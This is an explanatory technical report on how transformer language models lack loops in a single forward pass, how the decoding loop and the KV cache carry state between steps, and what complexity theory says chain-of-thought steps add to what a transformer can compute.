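# Chain of thought and token-by-token generation as loops and branches in transformers

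## Loops, branches and the transformer's forward pass

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In each forward pass, software runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. Models often generate intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before an answer, such as the lines of a long sum.

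Ordinary computer programs use loops to repeat work and branches to choose between courses of action. A forward pass in the standard transformer design has neither, yet language models do things that look iterative, such as carrying digits through a long multiplication, or trying one approach to a proof, dropping it and trying another. Complexity theorists try to explain this by studying what a network of a given shape can compute, and interpretability researchers by studying what happens inside trained networks. Both groups use terms from programming.

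### Control flow in an ordinary program

The five lines of Python below start from a positive whole number `n`. They halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and count the rounds until it reaches 1.

```
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0: n = n // 2
    else:          n = 3 * n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
```

Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run. Straight-line code runs each instruction once, from top to bottom. The `if` creates a branch, where a computed value (whether `n` is even) determines which instruction runs next. The `while` creates a loop, and the input determines how many times it repeats. Starting from 6, the values are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the loop runs eight times. Starting from 27, it runs 111 times.

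A control-flow graph represents a program as blocks of straight-line code connected by arrows. Control enters a block only at its top and leaves only at its bottom.

| Block | Code | Next block |
|---|---|---|
| A | `steps = 0` | B |
| B | is `n` equal to 1? | exit if yes, C if no |
| C | is `n` even? | D if yes, E if no |
| D | `n = n // 2` | F |
| E | `n = 3 * n + 1` | F |
| F | `steps = steps + 1` | B |

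The arrow from F to B is a back edge because it returns to a block that control must have passed through to reach F. Without this edge, the program would have no loop and would run one round at most. Data flow, unlike control flow, describes which values each calculation uses. The old value of `steps` in block F comes from A in the first round and from F itself in every later round.

This graph matters to people who recover programs from binaries, because machine instructions have no `while` or `if`. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 studies, lists control structures among the things that compilation discards, along with variable types and function boundaries. Decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra therefore rebuild the control-flow graph from the jumps in the machine code, and a later stage, called structuring, turns the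 graph back into loops and conditionals. One early method, from the decompiler dcc, repeatedly divides the graph into regions with a single entrance and collapses each loop or conditional it recognises. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural networks, traces these stages to Cifuentes's 1994 dissertation and says they are still central. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models as decompilers, notes that when the heuristics fail, for example on heavily optimised or obfuscated code, the output is full of `goto` statements that people struggle to follow.

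The graph is worth this effort because it covers every possible run. Someone who only watched the program run on 8 would see 4, 2, 1 and conclude that it halves numbers, because that run never reaches block E. Abusabha and Hwang report the same weakness in tools that infer variable types by running a binary, because these tools collect evidence only from the paths that the chosen inputs take.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched the parts of a neural network to the parts of a running program. The parameters (the numbers fixed by training) correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor, the activations (the vectors computed on a given input) to the program's memory, and single neurons or directions in activation space to variables. Olah argued that finding the variables is the central task. His table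 of correspondences doesn't include control flow, and a single forward pass has very little of it.

### One forward pass, step by step

A forward pass starts from a list of tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard formal description. Each token $w_i$ becomes a vector of $d$ numbers, the sum of an embedding that depends on the token and an encoding that depends on its position:

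$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

From here on, every position has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers don't overwrite the vector outright, an attention head many layers later can read information that an early layer wrote at another position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this property and adds that different kinds of information occupy different subspaces of the stream.

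Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between positions. Take the text "Fido is a", an example from nostalgebraist's post *information flow in transformers*. The token "a" alone gives no hint that "dog" should follow, so the vector at "a" has to take in something from "Fido". An attention head does this with three learned matrices, which turn each position's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

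$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad y_i = W^{(O)} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The middle formula is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The sums stop at $i$ because this kind of language model masks later positions, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. A layer has several heads in parallel, and all their outputs go into the residual stream.

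The second part is a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result again goes into the stream. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step called layer normalisation.)

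After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks the next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that everything up to the probabilities is deterministic. The sampling procedure can choose at random according to those probabilities or always take the top-scoring token.

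The layers are a composition of functions, $\mathcal{L}^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{L}^{(1)}$, applied to the embedded text. Layer 1 runs first and layer $L$ runs last on every input. The post by nostalgebraist describes the pass in programming terms, as a function that must write to and read from a series of memory blocks, each exactly once and in a set order. A small transformer has around 10 such blocks and a very large one has 100 or more. The function cannot return from block 16 to block 4, whatever values it computes.

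According to the essay *Software 2.0*, one practical attraction of neural networks is that a typical forward pass always takes the same number of arithmetic operations, whatever the input contains, and cannot fall into an accidental infinite loop. A transformer does need more operations for a longer text, but the number depends on the text's length and not on its content. For each length there is one fixed graph of operations, and the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path through it leads back to its start.

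A transformer's source code contains `for` loops, such as those over layers and heads. Their lengths depend only on the architecture and the size of the input, so a compiler could unroll them all into straight-line code before the model processes any tokens. The control-flow graph of a standard forward pass is therefore a single block with one entrance and one exit. The `while` loop above can't be unrolled this way because its number of iterations isn't known in advance.

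### Selection by weighting

None of this means that a pass treats all inputs alike. The way it selects just differs from a jump, and the `if` in the example can be rewritten to show how:

```
even = 1 - n % 2
n = even * (n // 2) + (1 - even) * (3 * n + 1)
```

These two lines contain no branch. They always compute both results, multiply the wanted one by 1 and the other by 0, and add the products. Processors have similar instructions, such as the conditional move, which copies a value from one register to another only if some condition holds. The program continues with the next instruction either way.

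Attention weights select which positions a head reads from. Suppose a head's scores for three earlier tokens are 4, 0 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the output is almost entirely the first token's value vector. With scores of 0, 4 and 0, it is almost entirely the second's. Both cases run the same multiplications in the same order. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes heads this way, with attention scores making the selection and a linear write back into the stream. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the selection is a matter of degree, although a weight can be small enough not to matter.

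Feed-forward layers select in a similar way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

On this reading, $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is a pattern detector and $w^{\text{out}}_u$ is a stored vector. The better the input matches the pattern, the more of the stored vector the neuron adds to the stream. With ReLU as $g$, a neuron whose pattern does not match adds exactly zero, which makes it closer to a conditional move, although the hardware still does the multiplication that produces the zero.

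Weighting can therefore replace an `if`, but it cannot directly replace a `while` loop of unknown length. A fixed stack of operations can at best hold a set number of copies of the loop body and switch off the ones it does not need. For the Collatz loop, a hundred copies would be enough for 6, which reaches 1 in 8 steps, but not for 27, which takes 111. Sometimes a cleverer method needs fewer sequential steps, so this limit does not prove that any particular task is out of reach. Complexity theory has more exact results.

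Some transformers do branch during the forward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, some feed-forward layers consist of parallel networks called experts, and a small router network sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do not run for that token. The branching is limited, because every route leads forward to the next layer and the graph still has no back edge.

Looped transformers do repeat, since they run the same layers several times before producing a token. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) also provides good evidence for selection by weighting in these models. It took looped models trained to follow links in a graph, froze the shared layers, and trained only a linear layer at the boundary between one loop and the next. Changing only the vectors that entered the loop could make the frozen layers move one link ahead or two. Copying attention patterns from a one-link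 run into a two-link run, or the reverse, also switched the target. In a separate language task with Ouro, another looped model, attention patterns again carried much, but not all, of the effect. The same layers could therefore perform different steps depending on the attention weights computed from the data. The paper warns against equating one loop with one step of an algorithm, because its models could advance a different number of graph steps in a single loop, or stay at a target they had already reached. Chaining the controls worked across two successive loops, with an accuracy that depended on the order, but got worse over longer chains.

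### Circuits, chains of thought and the missing loop

With control flow this simple, interpretability has mostly studied data flow, and its usual unit is the circuit: a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Usage varies a little. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit as the path through attention heads and feed-forward layers that computes some behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues show what such paths look like in the smallest interesting case, a model with two layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward part. If the attention weights are held fixed, each head reduces to a matrix, $W^1$ or $W^2$, and the output for an input $x$ splits into four terms:

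$$xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The first term skips both heads, the next two pass through one head each, and in the last term the second head processes the first head's output. No term has the first head processing the second head's output. Any circuit inside a single forward pass follows this one-way order, however complex it is.

Complexity theorists use the word "circuit" differently, for a loop-free network of logic gates, which this report calls a "Boolean circuit". Kolaitis and Sengupta define a Boolean circuit as an acyclic graph for inputs of one fixed length, which is why theorists find it natural to compare transformers with Boolean circuits.

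Chain of thought means the intermediate tokens a model generates before its answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta use the term for the process and give it a precise form. Let $F(w)$ be the token that a forward pass yields on the text $w$, and let a dot stand for appending. Then the text after $i$ steps is

$$F^0(w) = w, \qquad F^i(w) = F^{i-1}(w) \cdot F\big(F^{i-1}(w)\big)$$

The output of one pass is part of the input to the next, and that is the return path that no single pass contains.

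Suppose a model writes out the number sequence from the five-line program and gets every number right. It has to produce eight further numbers starting from 6 and 111 starting from 27, using the same layers each time. If a pass has no loops, the repetition could come from several places. Each pass could do one round and write the result into the growing text. Some of the repetition could also happen inside a pass, which would compute several rounds in sequence, with only part of the work appearing in the text. Vectors stored from earlier passes could carry some of it too. An analyst would have to study something different in each case, and a circuit found in one pass may be the whole algorithm or only one round of it.

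## The decoding loop and the state it carries

The loop that turns the scores from each forward pass into a text is a few lines of ordinary code outside the neural network:

```
text = prompt
while True:
    scores = forward_pass(text)
    token  = choose(scores, random_draw())
    text   = text + [token]
    if token == STOP or len(text) == LIMIT:
        break
```

Each trip round this loop is one decoding step. The weights stay the same throughout, so any difference between step 49 and step 50 has to come from `text` or from the random draw. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as the same recursion that Kolaitis and Sengupta use for chain of thought, in different symbols. With the random draw at step $k$ added as $r_k$, it is

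$$S_0 = \text{prompt}, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k, r_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ runs the forward pass and chooses a token, and $\oplus$ appends that token. Levy and colleagues omit $r_k$ from the formula and note that the random seed can count as part of the call. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token, so $r_k$ has no effect and the prompt alone determines the whole run.

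The state of a process is the information at one step that, together with the weights and any random draw, determines what happens next. In the equation, the text $S_k$ is enough to serve as the state. In practice, software also keeps a large store of vectors between steps, and some researchers call that store the state.

### One step with and without a cache

Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a". Without any stored vectors, the software runs all three positions through all the layers, uses the scores at the third position to choose "dog", and throws the rest away. The next step runs four positions, and the first three go through the same calculations as before. They also give the same results, because no position can draw on later ones. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as a formal property. If $h_i^{(\ell)}(s)$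 is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ on the text $s$, then for any further token $w$

$$h_i^{(\ell)}(s \cdot w) = h_i^{(\ell)}(s)$$

The software can therefore compute each position once and store its key and value from every layer in the KV cache for later positions to use. The cache omits queries because only the position that produced a query uses it.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides cached generation into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, each step runs only the newest token through the layers. Each layer appends that token's key and value to its part of the cache, and the token's query then attends to all the keys and values there, including its own.

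To generate 50 tokens from a 100-token prompt, the loop runs 100 + 101 + … + 149 = 6,225 positions through the layers without a cache and 149 with one.

### Tokens as the state

Levy and colleagues argue that only the tokens persist from step to step. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word, and they continue until they have written the solution. They would write down intermediate results, and they might also do several mental calculations for each word or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

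Their second example replaces the language model with a much simpler function, one that computes Catalan numbers. These numbers turn up in counting problems and follow the rule

$$C_0 = 1, \qquad C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

Each call to the function reads the record of numbers so far and appends the next one. After six calls the record is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The last call used all five earlier numbers to compute 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42. The record contains none of these multiplications, so a function that looked the numbers up in a table would leave the same record.

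Levy and colleagues then change the function in two ways. One version computes two numbers per call and writes only the second. It needs three calls, leaves the record 1, 5, 42, and recomputes the missing numbers as needed. The other version adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. Its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which works just as well for the function but misleads anyone who assumes these are the numbers it computed.

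They conclude that a state only has to contain what the next step needs, not a description of how earlier steps arrived at it. The Catalan examples show that this is possible, but how closely real models' chains of thought resemble the shifted list is an empirical question that a toy function can't settle.

### The cache as the state

Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, calls the KV cache the model's working memory. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* argues that the cache is an internal state in the systems-theory sense, because it summarizes all the past inputs that the next step needs. The post *information flow in transformers* counts its memory blocks, which are the cached keys and values, as program state. On this view, the state is the cache plus the newest token, which has not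 yet been through the layers.

Levy and colleagues answer that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Magarshak uses the phrase "working memory" but proves the same thing: with fixed weights and no randomness inside the pass, the keys and values at position $i$ are a function of tokens 1 to $i$. The paper also proves that, in exact arithmetic, one could read the tokens back from the cache, because different tokens have different embeddings and, for almost any choice of weights, different keys in the first layer.

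Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, spell out the calculation and test it. In each layer, the key and value at position $i$ are

$$k_i = R_i\, W_K\, \bar h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\, \bar h_i$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the rescaled residual stream vector that enters the layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $R_i$ is a rotation that depends only on the position. Anyone who has the residual stream can therefore compute the keys and values. The residual stream in turn comes from the layer below, and so on down to the token embeddings.

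The team tested six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They first recorded the residual stream, recomputed the keys and values from it and compared them with the cached ones. The difference was exactly zero in every layer with full attention. They then asked each model to explain why the sky is blue and had it generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by rerunning the entire text at every step. Under greedy decoding, each model produced the same tokens both ways, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

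In a third test, the team ran a model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the residual stream of the second run with that of the first at a single layer. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. This result was inevitable because nothing from the question about France remained above the replaced layer, so the test mainly confirms that the code follows the design. The generation test was also small, with one prompt and 30 tokens per model. Most of the support for redundancy comes from the architecture itself, and the experiments found no evidence against it in models with full attention.

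In 29 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. The recomputed values in these layers were exact, but the keys were not, because the stored keys had rotations counted from the start of the window and the recomputed ones from the start of the text. When the team ran their recomputation method on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the model's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. It fell because the method skipped the sliding window's position and masking rules, not because the cache holds extra information. Those rules depend only on where each token stands in the text. When the team reran the full model normally in the generation test, Gemma gave the same 30 tokens as with its cache.

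Rounding is a more serious complication. Computers round intermediate results, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and software with a cache adds numbers in a different order from software without one. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without a cache. In all 31,500 pairs of runs, the two texts differed somewhere in the first 128 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, on 600 problems per model, no token differed.

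The size of the 16-bit effect is doubtful. In the main comparison, the average KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was above 10. In the comparison with 32-bit arithmetic, the 16-bit figure for the same models was about 0.11, and only about 1% of tokens changed. A value above 10 is also hard to reconcile with the rounding error of 0.036% that Chodavarapu and Xu measured, and Qasim and colleagues saw no changed tokens in their own 16-bit runs. It is safer to conclude only that rounding can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, after which the two texts diverge. To that extent, a real cache holds a trace of the order in which the hardware did its sums, which is not in the tokens.

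### Redundant, but in use

The tokens determine every key and value in the cache, just as the number 27 determines all 111 rounds of the five-line program. But someone who has only the number 27 must still do 50 rounds to learn the 50th value, and the keys and values must likewise be computed from the tokens. Later positions read these keys and values, which contain the results of work already done. For example, if the layers at an early position have determined that "bank" means a river bank, a later position can get this result through attention instead of computing it again. This holds whether the software kept the vector in memory or recomputed it a moment ago.

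The whiteboard analogy leaves this out. A closer version would let the person keep private notes from every visit, with one page for each layer. While writing page 6 today, the person could read page 5 from today and from every earlier visit, but they could not read any page 5 while writing page 2.

Models generate different text when cached vectors are discarded and not recomputed. Qasim and colleagues tested five published methods that save memory by dropping part of the cache, on two small Qwen models with a 512-token text. Even when a method kept 384 of the 512 entries, only 6% to 28% of the generated tokens matched those generated with the full cache. These percentages exaggerate the damage, since one changed token can change every token after it, but they still show that the models depended on the discarded entries.

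So both descriptions of the state are correct, but for different purposes. Restarting a run on another machine requires only the text, the weights and the random draws. Explaining how a result from step 20 affected step 40 also requires looking at the keys and values, because the result may never have appeared in the text.

### The only way back to the first layer

The rule about the pages of notes strictly limits what the cache can do. A grid with 3 layers and 4 tokens is enough to prove this.

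```
layer 3     h(3,1)    h(3,2)    h(3,3)    h(3,4)
layer 2     h(2,1)    h(2,2)    h(2,3)    h(2,4)
layer 1     h(1,1)    h(1,2)    h(1,3)    h(1,4)
row 0       token 1   token 2   token 3   token 4
```

Here $h(\ell, i)$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and row 0 holds the embedded tokens. Layer $\ell$ computes $h(\ell, i)$ from the vectors in the row below at positions 1 to $i$. Every link in the grid therefore goes up exactly one row, either straight up or diagonally to the right. A path with $m$ links climbs $m$ rows, so no path inside the grid can have more than three links or return to a row it has left.

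A result that first appears in $h(2,2)$ is available only to $h(3,2)$, $h(3,3)$ and $h(3,4)$. It is not available to $h(1,3)$ or $h(2,3)$, even though the software computes them later during generation. A result that first appears in $h(3,2)$ is not available to any other vector in the grid.

Now suppose token 1 is the prompt and the decoding loop produces the other three. The scores computed from $h(3,1)$ determine the choice of token 2, which adds a link from row 3 down to row 0. Two more links like it run from $h(3,2)$ to token 3 and from $h(3,3)$ to token 4. No other link leads down, because the cache supplies only links that lead up and to the right, and nothing else passes between steps. The longest path now climbs all three layers at position 1, drops to token 2, climbs again, and so on up to $h(3,4)$. It passes through 4 × 3 = 12 layers, compared with at most 3 without the token links.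 The sampled token is thus the back edge of the process, the counterpart of the arrow from block F to block B in the five-line program.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the same argument for transformers of any size, and use it to measure how long a computation can run without passing through readable text. They contrast transformers with networks that have recurrent blocks, in which a layer passes information to the same layer at the next token. A computation can then take a step for every token as well as for every layer, without any of its results appearing in the text.

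The argument applies only to the standard design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that feed continuous vectors back to the input. Some other experimental designs let shallow layers attend to keys and values from deep ones. Either change lets information return from deep layers to shallow ones without passing through the written tokens.

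The restriction exists to speed up training. The whole text is already known during training, so the software can run layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2 at every position, and so on. *Information flow in transformers* explains that this would be impossible if layer 1 at "is" could read the last layer's result at "Fido", because the software would have to finish "Fido" before starting "is". With the restriction, the software computes the same thing whether it processes tokens one at a time, as in generation, or in parallel, as in training.

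### What happens when nothing goes back

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe how the grid can limit a model that has to keep track of a changing situation. Let $s_t$ be the model's record of the situation after input $x_t$, with the update rule $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. If each update has to wait for the previous result, $s_t$ must sit at a higher layer than $s_{t-1}$, and after enough updates the layers run out. Some update rules avoid this because many updates can be combined in a few layers. If the model writes the record out as tokens, the next pass can read it from the first layer up.

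Mozer and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun on the model Gemma 2 9B. In a story about a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank, the vector at "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and represented a river bank only in deeper ones. The shallow layers at later positions could not use the resolved meaning. According to the earlier study, this delay led to errors on later questions, such as whether the man was likely to find a cash machine there.

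In their other example, a guessing game, they asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model hadn't written a number down, but that doesn't fully explain the failure, because it could have worked out from its earlier answers which numbers remained possible. In a second game, Gemini 3 Thinking did write the number 42 in its chain of thought. When the user guessed 42, the model again answered "lower", although according to Mozer and colleagues the number was still part of its input. Writing a value down makes it available to the first layer of every later pass, but the model also has to use it. These are single conversations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

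### How much a token can carry

Qasim and colleagues give the dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, which make it possible to compare the two routes between steps. The model has 34 layers, with 4 sets of keys and values in each layer. Every key and every value consists of 256 numbers of 2 bytes each. For each token, the cache therefore stores

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

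or about 1.1 million bits. The usual figure for the vocabulary of Gemma 3 is about 262,000 tokens. Picking one of them conveys at most $\log_2 262{,}000 \approx 18$ bits. (The exact vocabulary size hardly matters, since halving it would take away only one bit.) The route through the cache is therefore some 62,000 times as wide as the route through the token.

These figures measure the cache's capacity, most of which cannot hold new information. Magarshak proves that each position adds, on average, no more information to the cache than its token adds to the text. For typical language models on fluent English, this limit is 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token. It is zero under greedy decoding, because the prompt already determines every later token.

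The 18 bits still limit how much of one pass's work can reach the first layer of the next. Suppose a pass has worked out a plan with five parts. The whole plan won't fit in one token, but the model can write it out over many steps, at up to 18 bits each. It can also leave parts of the plan in the cached vectors, where later positions can read them, but only from higher layers. Someone reading the text might see no sign of the parts left there.

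### A state that grows

A recurrent neural network, the older design for processing text, also works through its input one token at a time, but its state is a set of vectors of fixed size. Each update $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ replaces the old state with a new one. The whole state goes back into the same layers at the next step, so the back edge is as wide as the state. The drawback is that the network must select what to keep as each token arrives, before it is clear what later steps will need. Mozer and colleagues describe the transformer as doing the opposite, keeping its whole history and often putting off the selection until the information is needed. They mention a test from the 1990s in which a network had to retain one early piece of information over a long gap. A transformer can look that information up, but the task was hard for recurrent networks, and this was a large part of the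 motivation for the LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design.

The decoding loop only appends tokens. The five-line program has one memory cell for `n` and overwrites it in every round. A model that writes out the same calculation from 6 produces 6, 3, 10, 5 and so on, and the old values stay in the text. To change a variable, the model has to write a new value, and later passes have to pick out the latest one. A wrong number also stays, and later positions can still attend to it after the model has written a correction. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, can rewrite its memory, so proofs that the decoding loop can simulate one have to work around this restriction.

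The text is "never overwritten" only as long as the software keeps all of it as input. Whether the cache is overwritten depends on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the sliding-window layers use a rotating buffer, so new keys and values replace the oldest ones once the window is full. Only the caches of the 5 full-attention layers then keep growing, by a total of 2 × 5 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes per token. The other 29 layers have a fixed-size memory, like a recurrent network, but it always keeps the most recent tokens, regardless of their content.

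## How extra steps raise what a transformer can compute

Because each sampled token is fed back into the first layer, a transformer with 34 layers that generates 1,000 tokens can run 34,000 layer computations in sequence, each depending on the one before. A longer sequence doesn't necessarily let the transformer solve more problems, because the extra steps may do nothing useful, so complexity theorists have tried to work out which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of decoding steps. Their theorems are about idealised transformers, and the results can depend on small differences in the assumptions about attention or rounding.

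### Depth, time and Turing machines

The size of a Boolean circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes if each gate computes its output as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length $n$, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. They usually also require that one simple procedure can generate the whole family, a condition called uniformity.

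The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that a circuit family can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All gates except NOT can take any number of inputs. The smaller class $\mathrm{AC}^0$ is defined the same way but without majority gates.

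Parity, the question of whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones, is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ but not in $\mathrm{AC}^0$. Majority gates, with constant inputs added to shift the threshold, can test in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to $n$. A few more layers of gates find the exact count from these answers and check whether it is odd. The circuit's depth does not depend on $n$, as $\mathrm{TC}^0$ requires.

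A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a control state, which is one of a short list of modes. At each step, the machine looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the new control state, the symbol to write and whether the head moves left or right. The class P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of $n$. P includes all of uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and most theorists believe it is much larger, but nobody has proved that the two differ, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory.

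### One pass with a fixed number of layers

To show that a forward pass stays inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, theorists replace every operation in it with a small Boolean circuit. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the model stores every number with a few times $\log n$ bits, which is enough to represent a position in the text. Multiplying or comparing two numbers this short takes only constant depth. Attention is harder because it averages up to $n$ vectors. It needs majority gates, which can add $n$ short numbers in constant depth. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a constant number of gate layers, so a fixed number of transformer layers still has constant depth.

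With fewer bits per number, the pass can compute even less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a pass falls into $\mathrm{AC}^0$ if the number of bits stays constant while the text grows, so it cannot compute parity on long inputs. An example from Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, helps explain why. In one very small number format, 9 does not exist and rounds to 8, so a running total that reaches 8 stays there no matter how many times the computer adds 1.

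Tracking five cups under repeated shuffling is the standard example of a problem that theorists believe is outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Each input token is one way of rearranging the cups, and the question is whether all five end up where they started. This is the word problem for $S_5$, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects. The order of the shuffles matters, and no known method combines them all in constant depth. In 1986, Barrington proved that the problem is as hard as any in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, a class that contains $\mathrm{TC}^0$. So if the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no fixed-depth pass with logarithmic precision can solve it for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a similar argument for deciding whether one point in a directed graph can reach another, and for solving systems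 of linear equations. Each of these conclusions depends on its own unproved assumption about complexity classes.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers. A transformer with more layers could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this pairwise method to recognise any regular language in a single pass whose depth grows with $\log n$. (A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, can recognise.) A large model may therefore track the cups through many shuffles in one pass. The theorem only guarantees that it fails at some length, and only if the conjecture is true.

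### Results by number of decoding steps

Let $\mathrm{CoT}(r)$ be the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with on the order of $r(n)$ decoding steps, and $\mathrm{TIME}(r)$ the class that some Turing machine can solve in on the order of $r(n)$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2)$$

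where the tilde means that the bound ignores factors such as $\log n$ and its powers. The left half holds for $r$ up to any power of $n$ and means that a transformer needs no more than about one token for each step of the machine.

The right half comes from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine that keeps the KV cache on its tapes. For each of the $n + r$ positions, the machine goes through the keys and values of all earlier positions, on the order of $(n+r)^2$ pairs in total. Merrill and Sabharwal also bounded the memory needed by dropping the cache. If the machine stores only the written tokens and recomputes everything else, about $r + \log n$ cells are enough, but the simulation takes longer.

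| Decoding steps | What the transformer can solve | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Fixed depth, logarithmic precision |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Fixed depth, logarithmic precision |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, and nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time | Logarithmic precision; for the positive result, also averaging hard attention and projected pre-norm |
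| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | As for $n$ steps, and positions do not attend to themselves |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Precision grows without limit; attention and position encodings vary between proofs |

Under averaging hard attention, a head divides its attention equally among the positions with the top score and ignores the others. Projected pre-norm lets a layer rescale a chosen part of a vector, whereas standard models rescale the whole vector. The positive results depend on these idealisations, but the upper bounds hold without them.

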